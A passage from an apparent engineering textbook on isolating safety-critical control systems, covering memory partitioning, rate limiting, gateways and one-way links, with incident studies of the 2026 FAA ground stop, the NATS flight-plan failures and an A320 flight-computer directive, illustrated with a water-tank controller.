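Freedom from interference covers only failures that spread from one part to another. Two parts can also fail together from a common cause, such as the loss of a shared power supply. Under ISO 26262, parts are independent only if they are protected from both kinds of failure. The valve program needs only freedom from interference by the note program, because losing the notes in the same power cut adds no danger. The float switch and the level sensor need independence because each is a backup for the other.

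### Memory protection and time slots

For memory protection, the operating system keeps a table of the memory ranges each program may read or write, and hardware in the processor checks every access against it. If the program that stores staff notes has its own partition and receives a note that is too long, the hardware stops the program when it tries to write the first byte outside its range. The note is lost, but the setpoint does not change.

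This protection has two gaps. The hardware only separates programs from each other, so if one program holds both a note and the setpoint, a long note can still overwrite the setpoint. Network cards and disk controllers can also often bypass the processor and its table when they write to memory, so they need their own protection unit.

The simplest way to protect the valve program's processor time is to give it the highest priority. That fails if the valve program has to wait for something a low-priority program is using, such as a locked file. ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft computers that run several functions, instead gives each partition its own fixed time slots in a repeating schedule.

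The tank's computer could run the valve program for the first 200 milliseconds of every second, the communication software for the next 300 and the note program for the next 400, with 100 in reserve. If the note program waits for a file server that is down, it uses up only its own 400 milliseconds, and the valve program still starts on time.

The schedule adds delay. A level reading that arrives just after the valve program's slot has ended waits about 800 milliseconds for the next one. The water can rise 4 mm in that time, which is harmless here, but that delay may be too long for a control surface on an aircraft. The slot must also be long enough for the program's longest possible run. If the valve program usually takes 20 milliseconds but might take 180, the processor is usually idle for most of the slot.

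On a processor with several cores, giving a program a time slot no longer guarantees that it will finish in time, because the cores usually share the path to memory. A note program that copies large files on one core can slow the valve program on another. If the valve program's longest run grows from 180 to 250 milliseconds, it no longer fits in its slot. Engineers can limit each core's memory traffic or leave the other cores idle during the critical slot, which wastes much of the processor's capacity.

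The software that enforces the tables and the schedule can override every program it separates, so it needs the integrity level of the most critical one. A separation kernel is an operating-system core reduced to enforcing this separation. John Rushby, who proposed the idea in 1981, wanted each partition to behave as if it ran on its own machine, with a fixed set of wires to the others. File systems and network software run inside partitions, where their faults stay contained. Keeping the kernel small makes the required integrity level practical to reach and may even allow a mathematical proof that the kernel is correct. Its configuration needs the same scrutiny, because a single wrong entry can give the note program access to the setpoint.

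### Network floods and rate limits

Memory tables and time slots only work inside one computer. The traffic that froze both pump controllers at Browns Ferry in 2006 arrived over a shared network. Even a slow network can overload a controller. The smallest Ethernet packet takes up 672 bits, including the required spacing, so a 10-megabit network can deliver about 14,900 packets a second. A controller that needs 0.1 milliseconds to read each packet would need 1.5 seconds of processor time for every second of traffic.

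The operators restarted the pump drives by switching the control power off and on and resetting the controllers. According to the NRC, the plant disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting the reactor, and did the same at Unit 2. The pumps could evidently run without the connection that had stopped them. The plant added its firewalls afterwards. It makes sense for any plant to check first whether a critical device needs its network connection at all, and then to limit the traffic if it does.

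A common rate limiter works like a bucket of tokens. The bucket holds at most B tokens and gains r tokens a second. Each message uses up one token, and the limiter discards any message that finds the bucket empty. In any period of t seconds, the number of messages that pass is therefore at most

B + r · t.

The tank's controller expects a setpoint message every five seconds, so r is 0.2 messages per second, and B can be 2. If a faulty device sends 250 messages a second, at most 2 + 0.2 · 60 = 14 of the 15,000 messages it sends in a minute get through.

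The limit has to apply to each physical connection separately. If the operator's screen shared a limiter with the faulty device, a genuine setpoint would have less than one chance in a thousand of getting through. Limiting by the sender number in each message is weaker, because a faulty or hostile device can change that number. The limiter should also run on separate hardware from the valve computer, which would otherwise spend its time discarding messages.

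### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, radio and radar feeds became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights over the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, halted all departures at 3:54 p.m. and allowed them again at 8:15 p.m. Some frequencies and radar feeds stayed reliable throughout, and every aircraft in the air landed safely.

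IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* reports that, according to the FAA, new equipment at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, was the apparent source of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. These attempts, only 200 to 250 a second, destabilised older equipment elsewhere on the network. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had been installing the El Dorado router that day. The Amarillo equipment was about three weeks old and began flooding the network when the El Dorado router went into operation.

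The parties agree that there was a flood but explain it differently.

The FAA blames the installation. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes the preliminary finding that the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, presented to Congress on 1 December. According to the finding, an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When he tried again on 13 November, he didn't know about a fault in the main fibre line, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, and the resulting configuration set off the flood over a backup copper line.

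L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent conversion of a circuit from copper to fibre. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the company has asked the router's manufacturer for a software change as a lasting fix.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router maker Juniper Networks, told reporters that the devices "did not fail". The company said that, based on what it knew at the time, the device had worked as the installer configured it.

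On 16 November, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, stressed the age of the Cisco equipment that the flood had destabilised, according to *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (Burke, 2026). On 2 December he shifted his emphasis, telling the Senate that the new router was sound but that L3Harris had configured and placed it in a way that made messages circulate. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* adds that he asked his department's inspector general that day to investigate the contractor and the FAA's oversight of it. He also said that L3Harris had not handed over its network logs. The company replied that FAA officials had been reviewing them at its headquarters since 14 November.

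These explanations overlap more than the statements suggest. A router can work exactly as configured and still send traffic that older equipment can't handle. The dispute is over whether the router's software needs to change or only the way contractors install it. Each party's answer puts at least part of the blame on someone else, and the FAA's finding is still preliminary.

The case for better separation holds whichever account is right, because in all of them equipment at one or two sites could disturb air traffic control across most of the country. Controllers reported trouble on both their primary and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026), so the backup was exposed to the same flood. Blocking the two sites stabilised the network, so an automatic limit at each site would probably have contained the flood, provided it counted the kind of message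 involved. Bedford said the episode had exposed a design flaw.

Earlier success with the same equipment gave little warning. The FAA said it had tested the router for a year and that 68 installations had gone well, according to Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*. If Bedford's account is right, this installation differed because a line was faulty, and successful installations on sound lines reveal little about what happens on a faulty one. The NRC had warned in its notice on Browns Ferry that major contributors to such failures include incompatible devices, expansion without an overall plan, and neglect of the conditions older devices need.

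After a similar router outage in November 2009, the FAA introduced procedural safeguards for design changes, but Bedford told Congress that he did not think they had been effective (WSB Radio, *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*). Unlike a procedure, a limit built into the network still works when a technician forces an installation through.

### Gateways that pass only listed messages

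A rate limit reduces the number of messages but still lets harmful ones through at the permitted rate. A gateway between two networks can also restrict what the messages contain. Engineers give it a list of permitted messages, with the sender, receiver, length, range of values and highest rate for each, and it discards everything else. In a car, such a gateway can pass the speed from the driving controls to the radio, so the radio can adjust its volume, and pass nothing in the other direction. The strictest gateways build a new message from the fields they have checked instead of forwarding the original, so no unchecked byte gets across.

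A gateway can't protect a safety-critical network if someone on the lower-integrity side can reprogram it. In 2015, researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could control a Jeep Cherokee's steering, throttle and brakes through its entertainment unit, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A separate chip in the unit handled messages to and from the vehicle bus, the network that connects the car's controllers. The researchers replaced that chip's software from the entertainment side, and other controllers on the bus then acted on its messages. A gateway therefore needs the same integrity level as the network it protects, and it should accept changes only through a physical connection on the protected side.

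Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology analysed 413 vehicle software vulnerabilities that the industry reported from 2022 to 2024. According to CHIP, their article in the *Software Quality Journal* reports that flaws a decade earlier were concentrated in the systems that control the vehicle directly. The share in mobile apps, web services and cloud systems has since almost tripled, and these flaws are increasingly rated serious or critical. Some are simple, such as an unchanged factory password.

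*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) examines 649 verified vulnerabilities from eight competitions held between January 2023 and April 2024. Authorisation flaws, which let someone act without permission, account for 36.4% of them. SUVs had significantly more vulnerabilities than saloons, concentrated in the entertainment unit.

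Neither count shows that vehicle controls have become safer. The share of flaws found in apps can triple just because cars now have more apps and more people examine them, and competitors look where they expect to find flaws. To judge separation, an engineer needs to know how many of these flaws give access to the steering or brakes, which a percentage by type doesn't show. The Jeep's entertainment unit would have counted as one flawed component among many, even though its connection to the bus made it dangerous.

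### One-way links

A one-way link is typically an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. It has no physical return path, so a fault or intruder on the receiving side cannot affect the sender through it. At the Hatch plant, such a link would have let the business computer monitor the control system but not reset its data.

A one-way fibre link protects the tank if it carries data from the tank to the office. If it were installed the other way round, it would keep the tank's data secret but still deliver a false forecast to the tank.

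A one-way link has no return path, so the sender can't detect whether a message arrived. It has to send each value repeatedly, with a sequence number so that the receiver can detect gaps. Ordinary network software requires replies, so each end needs a program that supplies them locally. The tank's setpoint can't be sent over a one-way link, because each exchange begins with a request from the tank's side.

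### The nuclear regulator's strict model

The US nuclear regulator combined several of these measures in guidance known as DI&C-ISG-04, which it first issued in September 2007. NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2009), the revised version, concerns nuclear safety equipment, which plants install in several redundant sets called divisions. For the links between a division and anything outside it, the main rules are:

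- A safety channel does its job without any information or resource from outside its division. Voting logic is an exception, because it has to combine inputs from several divisions.
- The channel accepts outside data only if the data supports or improves the safety function.
- A separate processor handles communication. It shares data with the safety processor only through a memory reserved for that purpose, where the safety processor has priority. If the safety processor can't get access in time, it completes its task without the data.
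- Every message has the same fields in the same places, and the sender transmits every value in every cycle, whether it has changed or not.
- No outside message can interrupt the safety processor or send it to a different part of its program.

Sending values even when they haven't changed keeps the network load constant, so an accident that changes hundreds of readings at once adds no traffic.

The guidance lists faults that the design must withstand, including some that black-channel protocols don't cover, such as messages too long for the receiver's memory, data in the wrong place within a message, and floods of messages. Nuclear safety systems must withstand any single failure. The guidance doesn't count a fault in non-safety equipment as that failure, so designers have to allow for both at once.

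The guidance advises against comparing sensors from different divisions inside the safety system, because one division could then influence another. It describes such comparisons as useful but recommends running them outside that system. Plausibility checks are compatible with this advice if they can raise an alarm but cannot block or delay a protective action. On the tank, the float switch should be able to close the inlet whatever the level sensor reads.

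The NRC doesn't prohibit two-way links. Even a non-safety workstation may operate safety equipment, but only through a priority module, a safety-grade device that receives conflicting commands and passes on the most important one. A safety command that moves equipment to its safe state overrides all others. Designers should test the module with every possible combination of inputs. Ten yes/no inputs give 1,024 combinations, which is manageable, but each additional input doubles the number.

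The guidance is strictest about maintenance computers. While a division is operating, a hardwired lock or an unplugged cable has to prevent changes to its software. A workstation that can change settings must be physically unable to reach more than one division at a time, and disconnecting it through software isn't acceptable. The Jeep research came after the guidance, but it is a good argument for this rule.

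NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls* lists DI&C-ISG-04 as closed because NRC incorporated it into a broader guide in July 2023. NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), the notice announcing that guide, states that plants don't have to comply with it. The guide describes one approach that NRC staff will accept, and a plant can propose another.

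### What separation costs, and when to share hardware

In the regulator's model, the communications processor and the shared memory count as safety equipment, like the processor they protect. The plant therefore pays to develop and test two processors to the highest standard instead of one. Separate computers also take up space and need their own wiring and power, and in an aircraft they add weight.

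More computers also mean more failures. Suppose a controller fails on average once in 50,000 hours. With ten functions on ten controllers, one controller fails about every 5,000 hours, or seven months, and a technician might leave a flag on after each repair. If all ten functions share one controller, it fails only about every six years, but each failure stops all ten functions.

Separation also blocks useful data, such as the tank's demand forecast. If a barrier blocks necessary work, staff will find a way around it. When software updates can't cross a one-way link, for example, somebody will carry them in on a memory stick, bypassing every gateway. Each transfer that the plant needs should have an official route with its own checks.

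Sharing has the most obvious benefit for operator screens. The NRC describes a digital workstation as essentially one device whose functions cannot be independent of each other. But it allows a single workstation to display and control all divisions, because the safety systems don't rely on that workstation. Operators must be able to perform every safety function with safety-grade controls alone. This seems a sensible compromise, since operators can also make mistakes when they have to gather readings from four separate screens.

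To decide whether two functions can share a computer, an engineer can ask what happens if the whole computer stops. If the valve program and the note program share a computer, the result is no worse than losing the valve program alone, so good partitions are enough. If the valve program shares a computer with the logic that closes the inlet when the float switch trips, one failure removes both the normal control and its backup. No partition can prevent that, so these two functions need separate hardware.

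### Which of the tank's links to cut

Each of the tank's links can now be kept, filtered, made one-way or cut:

| Link | Decision | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Level sensor, flow meters, float switch | Keep | Dedicated wires instead of the network |
| Setpoint from the operator's screen | Filter | Gateway that passes only the 19-byte message and its request, at a limited rate |
| Maintenance flag | Cut from the network | Key switch wired to the controller |
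| Free-text note | Cut | Separate computer |
| Demand forecast | Cut | Shown to the operator only |
| Level and valve position for the office | Make one-way | Outgoing optical fibre |
| Programming laptop | Cut during operation | Unplugged cable |

The setpoint takes the most work to separate. It involves an exchange of request and reply, which the nuclear guidance keeps away from the safety processor, so a communications processor handles the exchange and applies the acceptance rule. The rule compares the message with the current setpoint, the maintenance flag and the last measured level, so the valve processor writes these three values to the outgoing part of the shared memory. The valve processor also repeats the range check, which takes almost no computation. It must check the setpoint again whenever the maintenance flag comes on, because no message arrives at that moment to trigger the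 acceptance rule.

If a flood or a fault stops the communications processor, the valve program keeps the last accepted setpoint, which is never above 4.5 m, and can still close the valve in time. It also needs a built-in value, such as 2.0 m, to use after a restart until the first valid message arrives. Without that value, the program would depend on the office side of the gateway when the network may also be down.

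Showing the forecast to the operator still lets it affect the valve indirectly. An operator who believes a false forecast may raise the setpoint to prepare for demand that never comes. But the new setpoint has to pass the same rule as any other, so the worst result is a tank filled to 4.5 m.

A person with the programming laptop can change the software that enforces the protections in every other row of the table. The nuclear guidance allows new instructions to reach a safety processor only when its safety functions are bypassed or out of service. A technician should close a hand valve on the tank's inlet before plugging in the programming cable, and leave it closed until someone has tested the new program.

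## Choosing the response to rejected or corrupted data

When a check rejects a level reading, the tank's controller still has to set the valve, and the water may be rising. The response needs as much design work as the check because a wrong response can cause an accident, as it did on Ariane 501.

### Six responses

| Response | Safe when | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the message | The next message replaces it completely and arrives soon enough | Ignore a faulty setpoint message |
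| Hold the last good value | The process can't become dangerous before the hold ends | Keep using a level of 4.0 m for up to 150 seconds |
| Estimate the value | The estimate's error has a known limit | Calculate the level from the inlet meter |
| Use another source | The source measures the same thing and doesn't share the fault | Switch to a second level sensor |
| Reduce the service | The process is safer when it runs more slowly | Limit the inlet to a quarter of its flow |
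| Shut down | The stopped state is safe, and the process can reach it in time | Close the inlet |

Discarding a setpoint message does no lasting harm because each message carries the whole value. If the messages carried changes instead, such as "lower by 0.2 m", losing that message would leave every later setpoint 0.2 m too high.

An estimate of the water level can stay usable for longer than a held value. The program can assume that nobody is drawing water and add the measured inflow to the last good level. If the inlet meter reads 0.002 m³/s too low, the estimate falls behind the true level by at most 0.5 mm/s. It therefore takes at least 100 seconds to be 50 mm too low, while a held value can be that far off after 10 seconds.

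Reducing the service also leaves more time to respond. At a quarter of its maximum flow, the inlet raises the water by 1.25 mm/s, so the rise from 4.0 m to 4.8 m takes 640 seconds instead of 160.

Closing the inlet prevents an overflow, but customers who draw 0.02 m³/s will empty a tank at 4.0 m in 800 seconds. If firefighters depend on that water, the shutdown creates another hazard. An aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state, so its computers have to keep some form of control, for instance by switching to a simpler controller. Air traffic control can stop departures but not the aircraft already in the air.

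### How long to hold a level reading

The hold time depends on the last good level h, the highest level the design allows, the fastest possible rise and the time the valve takes to close:

hold time = (highest allowed level − h) / fastest rise − closing time.

The tank's limit is 4.8 m, which leaves 0.2 m below the rim. From 4.0 m, the water takes at least 0.8 / 0.005 = 160 seconds to reach the limit. If the valve takes 10 seconds to close, the program must start closing it within 150 seconds.

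| Last good level | Longest hold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 550 s |
| 3.0 m | 350 s |
| 4.0 m | 150 s |
| 4.5 m | 50 s |
| 4.75 m or higher | 0 s |

A fixed hold time of 150 seconds would therefore be needlessly short at 2.0 m and dangerously long at 4.5 m. The calculation assumes that the inlet stays fully open, even if the program has commanded a smaller opening, because the valve may have stuck.

These times don't replace the 10-second age limit on level readings. When a reading passes that limit, the program should raise an alarm and stop treating the reading as current. When the hold time ends, the inlet has to start closing.

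The time limit on the hold runs from the sensor's last good reading, which may be well before the program detects a problem. If the sensor sticks while the inlet is fully open, the cumulative-sum test raises its alarm at the twelfth reading, when 12 of the 150 seconds have already passed. A slow drift shortens the hold more, because a reading that falls behind by 0.6 mm/s can be 300 mm too low at the alarm, which takes off another 60 seconds.

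Line 2 of the tank's program, which keeps the old level while the maintenance flag is on, is a hold without any time limit. This version adds one:

```
if level_valid and not maintenance:
    h = level
    measured_at = now
elif now - measured_at >= (4.8 - h) / 0.005 - 10:
    close_valve()        # and keep it closed
```

If a technician leaves the flag on at 3.0 m, the inlet now closes after just under six minutes, which prevents the overflow that previously occurred after 14 minutes. After a restart there is no last good level, so the inlet has to stay closed until a checked reading arrives.

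### The flight plan of 28 August 2023

NATS, which controls air traffic over the United Kingdom, designed its flight planning system to shut down when it met an error it could not handle. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, one flight plan triggered that response twice within about 20 seconds. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

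The flight plan was for a route from Los Angeles to Paris Orly and met the international rules. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, converted it to a European format and added waypoints, the named positions that describe a route. NATS's planning system then had to find the part of the route inside UK airspace and pass it to the National Airspace System (NAS), the core system that supplies controllers with flight data.

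The software found the entry point, a waypoint called APSOV, and began searching for the exit. It rejected the first two candidates, SITET and ETRAT, because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan. The third candidate was Deauville in France, coded DVL. The software accepted it because the original plan contained a DVL, but that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached the UK.

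The software now had a flight that left UK airspace before entering it. It detected this impossible sequence, raised a critical exception, disconnected itself from NAS and went into maintenance mode. The backup system took over at once, received the same plan, produced the same error and disconnected itself too.

The plan was well-formed and true, and it arrived on time at the system meant to read it, so it had none of the four kinds of fault that bad data can have. Its duplicate waypoint code was no reason to reject it either, since more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. The defect was in the receiving software, because the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed the logic NATS had specified for handling duplicate waypoints when it wrote the code.

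The exception kept a false route away from the controllers, but the same plan then blocked the recovery. A message switch feeds the planning system and deletes each message only when the planning system confirms that it has finished with it. In maintenance mode, the planning system sends no confirmation. Each time the engineers restored the connection, the switch sent the plan again and the planning system stopped again. The engineers had created a separate queue to hold back new messages, but the harmful one was still at the front of the old queue, and the switch had no way to remove a message after repeated failures.

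According to NATS's final report, the fault log recorded the shutdown and its time but did not identify the plan responsible. The specialist on call tried to fix the system remotely, then needed an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not contact the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure. Frequentis Comsoft knew how the switch and the planning system interacted, and estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes.

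Meanwhile, staff entered flight data by hand at about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. NATS began restricting flights at 11:00. NAS holds processed data for the next four hours, and this data ran out at 12:32. Automatic processing resumed at about 14:30, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03. Nobody reported a safety incident.

### Stopping or quarantining the message

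Quarantine means setting the harmful message aside for a person to examine while the system processes the rest. NATS told the panel it still considered stopping justified because the software couldn't determine whether the error affected one plan or many, and continuing with the others might have sent false routes to controllers. The software also couldn't hand this plan to staff, because the error prevented it from finishing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. A shutdown immediately raises an alarm and brings in an engineer. Frequentis Comsoft added that messages have to stay in order, since a later one may amend an earlier one and makes no sense without it.

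The panel was not convinced and concluded that the design should have included better mitigation, such as quarantining. Frequentis Comsoft agreed in hindsight that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving a plan that had already stopped the primary system.

The best evidence for quarantining is in an addendum to the panel's report. In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software and found that it would have sent this plan to staff and continued processing the others. That version had the same flaw in its search, but a separate test would have caught the nonsensical result. The test disappeared when the manufacturer rewrote much of the software in 2021, and NATS hadn't known that it existed. The obstacle to manual handling therefore came from the 2021 version, not from flight planning in general.

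NATS also argues that nobody could have been expected to foresee such a rare combination, because the system had processed over 15 million plans without meeting it. That may be true of the duplicate waypoints, but quarantine doesn't require anyone to foresee the cause. It needs only a general procedure for any message that makes the software fail, which CAA engineers also intended to pursue with NATS. Such a procedure could look like this:

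1. Before processing a message, write its number to storage that survives a crash.
2. If processing fails, restart from a copy of the data saved before that message.
3. Move the message to a separate queue, along with any later messages about the same flight, and keep them in order.
4. Send a person the full message and the time by which somebody has to deal with it.
5. Process a test message with a known result. Stop if the result is wrong, or if messages enter quarantine faster than staff can handle them.

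Step 5 addresses NATS's strongest objection, that the software can't determine how far the problem extends. If the test message works, the fault is probably confined to the quarantined plan, though one test can't prove it. In 2023 staff could enter about 60 plans an hour, so a single plan would have been easy to handle. They would normally have had time to do so, because flight data reaches NAS four hours before a controller needs it.

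Quarantine is unsafe if nobody checks the queue, because an aircraft may arrive without its data. It is also unsafe if the message has already damaged the system's stored data and the damage persists after the restart. In those cases, stopping is better if the people who take over can handle the load.

### Why the backup failed on the same message

The two planning systems stood in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds. According to NATS and Frequentis Comsoft, the backup was mainly for hardware and connection failures, and the separation suits that purpose. If each computer breaks down on average once in 10,000 hours, and the breakdowns are independent, both break down in the same hour about once in 100 million hours.

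Identical backup computers do not protect against harmful messages. The two systems ran the same software on the same type of hardware, and a program that receives the same input in the same state takes the same steps. A plan that stops one copy will therefore also stop the other, which engineers call a common-mode failure. If such a plan arrives once in 10,000 hours, both computers stop once in 10,000 hours, and adding a third or fourth copy would not change that rate.

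One remedy is diverse software, in which separate teams write programs for the same task. NATS uses it for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio communication with aircraft, but considers it too expensive for processing flight plans. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic service that uses diverse software for flight plans. It does not protect against a wrong specification, such as the one for the A330's angle-of-attack filter. In 2023, however, the specification was right and the programmers missed part of it, so a second team might well have included that part. Even the 2018 version would have kept running as a backup that day, although it lacked the changes made in the 2021 rewrite for new airspace rules.

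Keeping a harmful message away from the backup takes much less work. If the primary system records each message number before it starts processing, as in step 1 above, the backup can read the last number and quarantine that message without processing it. This works for any message that stops the software at once, but not for one that silently damages data and causes a failure an hour later.

People can also serve as a backup, but a single fault can affect both them and the system they back up. Aviation safety expert Jeff Guzzetti said the FAA normally moves work from a troubled facility to a neighbouring one, but could not do so during the US ground stop of November 2026 because the fault affected the entire network (WFTV, *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter*).

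### The corrupted flight data of 8 September 2026

Three years after the flight plan failure, another fault disrupted NATS. This time the damage arose inside NAS, after the system had accepted a valid request. In a preliminary report dated 16 September, NATS (2026) attributes the fault to an old, previously unknown software defect combined with very specific events that coincided.

NAS assigns each aircraft a code that identifies it on radar. At 10:00, the system was processing a manual request for such a code when a higher-priority task interrupted it. Free Press Journal's *UK Flight Chaos* quotes NATS as saying the request then "did not resume correctly". Its output was corrupted, which affected some later updates of flight data, all within about a millisecond.

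A similar fault could occur in the tank's controller. Suppose the setpoint changes from 4,095 mm to 4,096 mm, and the processor stores it in two bytes. The old value is 15 × 256 + 255 and the new one is 16 × 256 + 0. If a more urgent task reads the setpoint after the program writes the 16 but before it writes the 0, it gets 16 × 256 + 255 = 4,351 mm. This false value is below the limit of 4,500 mm, so a range check accepts it. Programmers can prevent this by blocking interruptions for those few instructions, or by writing the new value to a spare location and switching to it in a single step. The example shows the general type of error, but the details of the NAS defect may be quite different.

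The connection between NAS and the London Area Control system, which serves controllers of high-altitude traffic over England and Wales, dropped automatically. NATS says this built-in function localises serious errors when the software detects them. Engineers learned of the drop at 10:02, and by 10:06 the system appeared to have recovered. They kept investigating, but the connection dropped again at 12:32. NATS began restricting flights by 12:45, and the system failed completely at 13:32. After a restart in the afternoon, full service returned at 19:30.

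The disconnection protected the controllers from corrupted data. They could still talk to every aircraft and see it on radar, but they had to hand flights over to neighbouring control centres manually. This took more work, so they could safely handle fewer aircraft. The disconnection did not repair NAS, and Eastern Eye's *How did a software glitch lasting milliseconds ground thousands of flights?* explains that restrictions spread across the UK because NATS had to restart this shared system.

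The restored connection at 10:06 showed that the two systems could exchange messages again, but not that the stored data was correct. The corrupted data probably stayed in NAS for the next two and a half hours, although the published timeline doesn't prove that it caused the second disconnection. After an automatic disconnection, engineers should compare the stored data with an independent copy before they rely on it, or restore a copy from before the error.

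Reports differ on when NATS declared a major incident and how many flights were cancelled. Free Press Journal puts the declaration at 12:32, while Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* puts it after 13:32. According to NATS's own report, its chief executive told officials at 13:25 that a major incident was under way, which supports a declaration before 13:32. Several outlets also report 2,000 cancelled flights, but NATS's figure of more than 2,000 includes delays and diversions. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, whose report Infosecurity Magazine summarises, based its upper cost estimate on 1,800 cancellations.

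NATS promised a full report within 60 days. The CAA is conducting an independent review, with an initial report due by the end of January 2027 and a final one by 8 March, according to CAPA's *UK NATS publishes report on Prestwick centre technical issue in Sep-2026*. The review also covers a separate disruption on 21 September. EconoTimes' *Guardian Reports NATS Chief Joked About Unpopularity as CAA Reviews September Outage* (2026) reports that the review was still in progress on 11 November. The technical explanation above is therefore the operator's own and is still unconfirmed.

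Three months before the failure, CAA's *Addendum* (2026) stated that all 34 recommendations from the 2023 review were complete or part of long-term practice. NATS says the two failures are unrelated, and they did begin in different systems. Completing the recommendations from one failure can improve the response to the next, but it is weak evidence that no other old defect remains.

### The Airbus A320 elevator computer

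Stored data can also change without any software error. A high-energy particle that hits a memory chip can flip a bit between 0 and 1 without leaving a physical trace. Airbus suspected this kind of corruption after a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without pilot command on 30 October 2025. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital.

On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive after an aircraft had a brief and limited loss of altitude with the autopilot engaged throughout. The directive lists a malfunction of an elevator aileron computer, which helps move the control surfaces for pitch and roll, as a "possible contributing factor". According to the directive, in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected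 computers before the next passenger flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and most needed only a return to an earlier software version.

The pitch-down and the danger the regulator saw in this computer are well established, but the cause is less certain. Airbus stated that intense solar radiation "may" corrupt data critical to the flight controls, which describes a weakness of the computer but doesn't prove that radiation struck this one. If a particle was responsible, it may not have come from the sun, because cosmic rays from outside the solar system also flip bits.

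If an older program on the same hardware is safe enough to fly, the newer one was probably worse at detecting or correcting corrupted data. This is an inference from the remedy. The directive doesn't explain what the newer program did differently or why the computer's internal monitoring failed to prevent the movement.

A regulator can act to remove a suspected danger before it has proof. One regulator briefly grounded aircraft over a malfunction that might have been a contributing factor. This was reasonable because a quick remedy was available and the worst case was structural failure.

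### What memory protection and paired processors detect

A flipped bit can turn the tank's stored setpoint of 3,000 mm into 4,024 mm or 952 mm, both of which pass the range check. Error-correcting memory detects the error by storing extra check bits with each value. The Hamming code, a common method, also locates the error.

Take four data bits, 1011, and place them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word. The check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the memory chooses each one so that its group contains an even number of ones:

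- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The stored word is 0110011. If a particle flips the bit in position 6, the word becomes 0110001. Check 1 still has an even number of ones, but checks 2 and 4 don't. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the wrong bit, so the memory flips that bit back.

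If two bits flip, the same sum points to the wrong position, and the correction adds another error. An additional check bit over the whole word lets the memory detect this case and report an error instead. A 64-bit value needs eight check bits for this protection, which corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two. Three flipped bits can still leave a wrong value undetected. Many systems therefore regularly read their entire memory and repair single errors before more bits flip in the same word.

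Error correction protects a value only while it is in memory. If the processor miscalculates, it stores the wrong result together with check bits that match. A pair of processors can detect this if both perform the same calculation and a separate circuit compares the results. A difference shows that one is wrong but not which one, so the pair has to stop and let something else take over. With three processors, the two that still agree can continue.

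| Fault | Error-correcting memory | Two identical processors | Two diverse programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in memory | Corrects one, detects two in a word | Detect it if each has its own memory | Detect it if each has its own memory |
| Miscalculation in one processor | No | Detect it | Detect it if they run on separate processors |
| Badly interrupted operation, as in 2026 | No | Miss it if both are interrupted at the same instant | Detect it if only one has the defect |
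| Valid message that exposes a defect, as in 2023 | No | Miss it | Detect it if only one has the defect |

Diverse programs may also produce slightly different results even when both are correct, so comparing them requires a tolerance, and an error smaller than that tolerance goes undetected.

The tank's program can add a quick check for a few critical values. It stores each setpoint twice, once as the number of millimetres and once as 65,535 minus that number. A setpoint of 3,000 is stored with 62,535, and the two must add up to 65,535. A flipped bit in either number makes the sum wrong. So does the half-written setpoint of 4,351, because the second number is still the one stored for 4,095. The program runs this test immediately before every use of the setpoint. If the test fails, the program repeats it once in case an update was in progress. If it fails again, the program uses the built-in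 setpoint of 2.0 m, raises an alarm and requests a new setpoint from the operator's screen.

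## Limiting commands before they reach the actuator

Even if a setpoint passes the acceptance rule and stays uncorrupted in memory, the tank can still overflow if the program that turns the setpoint into a valve opening is wrong. To prevent this, a command limiter between the program and the valve compares each command with the present state of the tank, and blocks or reduces any command that would let the water rise too high. For some inputs, the limiter is also the only practical defence, because nobody can write a complete acceptance rule for them.

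### Inputs that no rule can fully check

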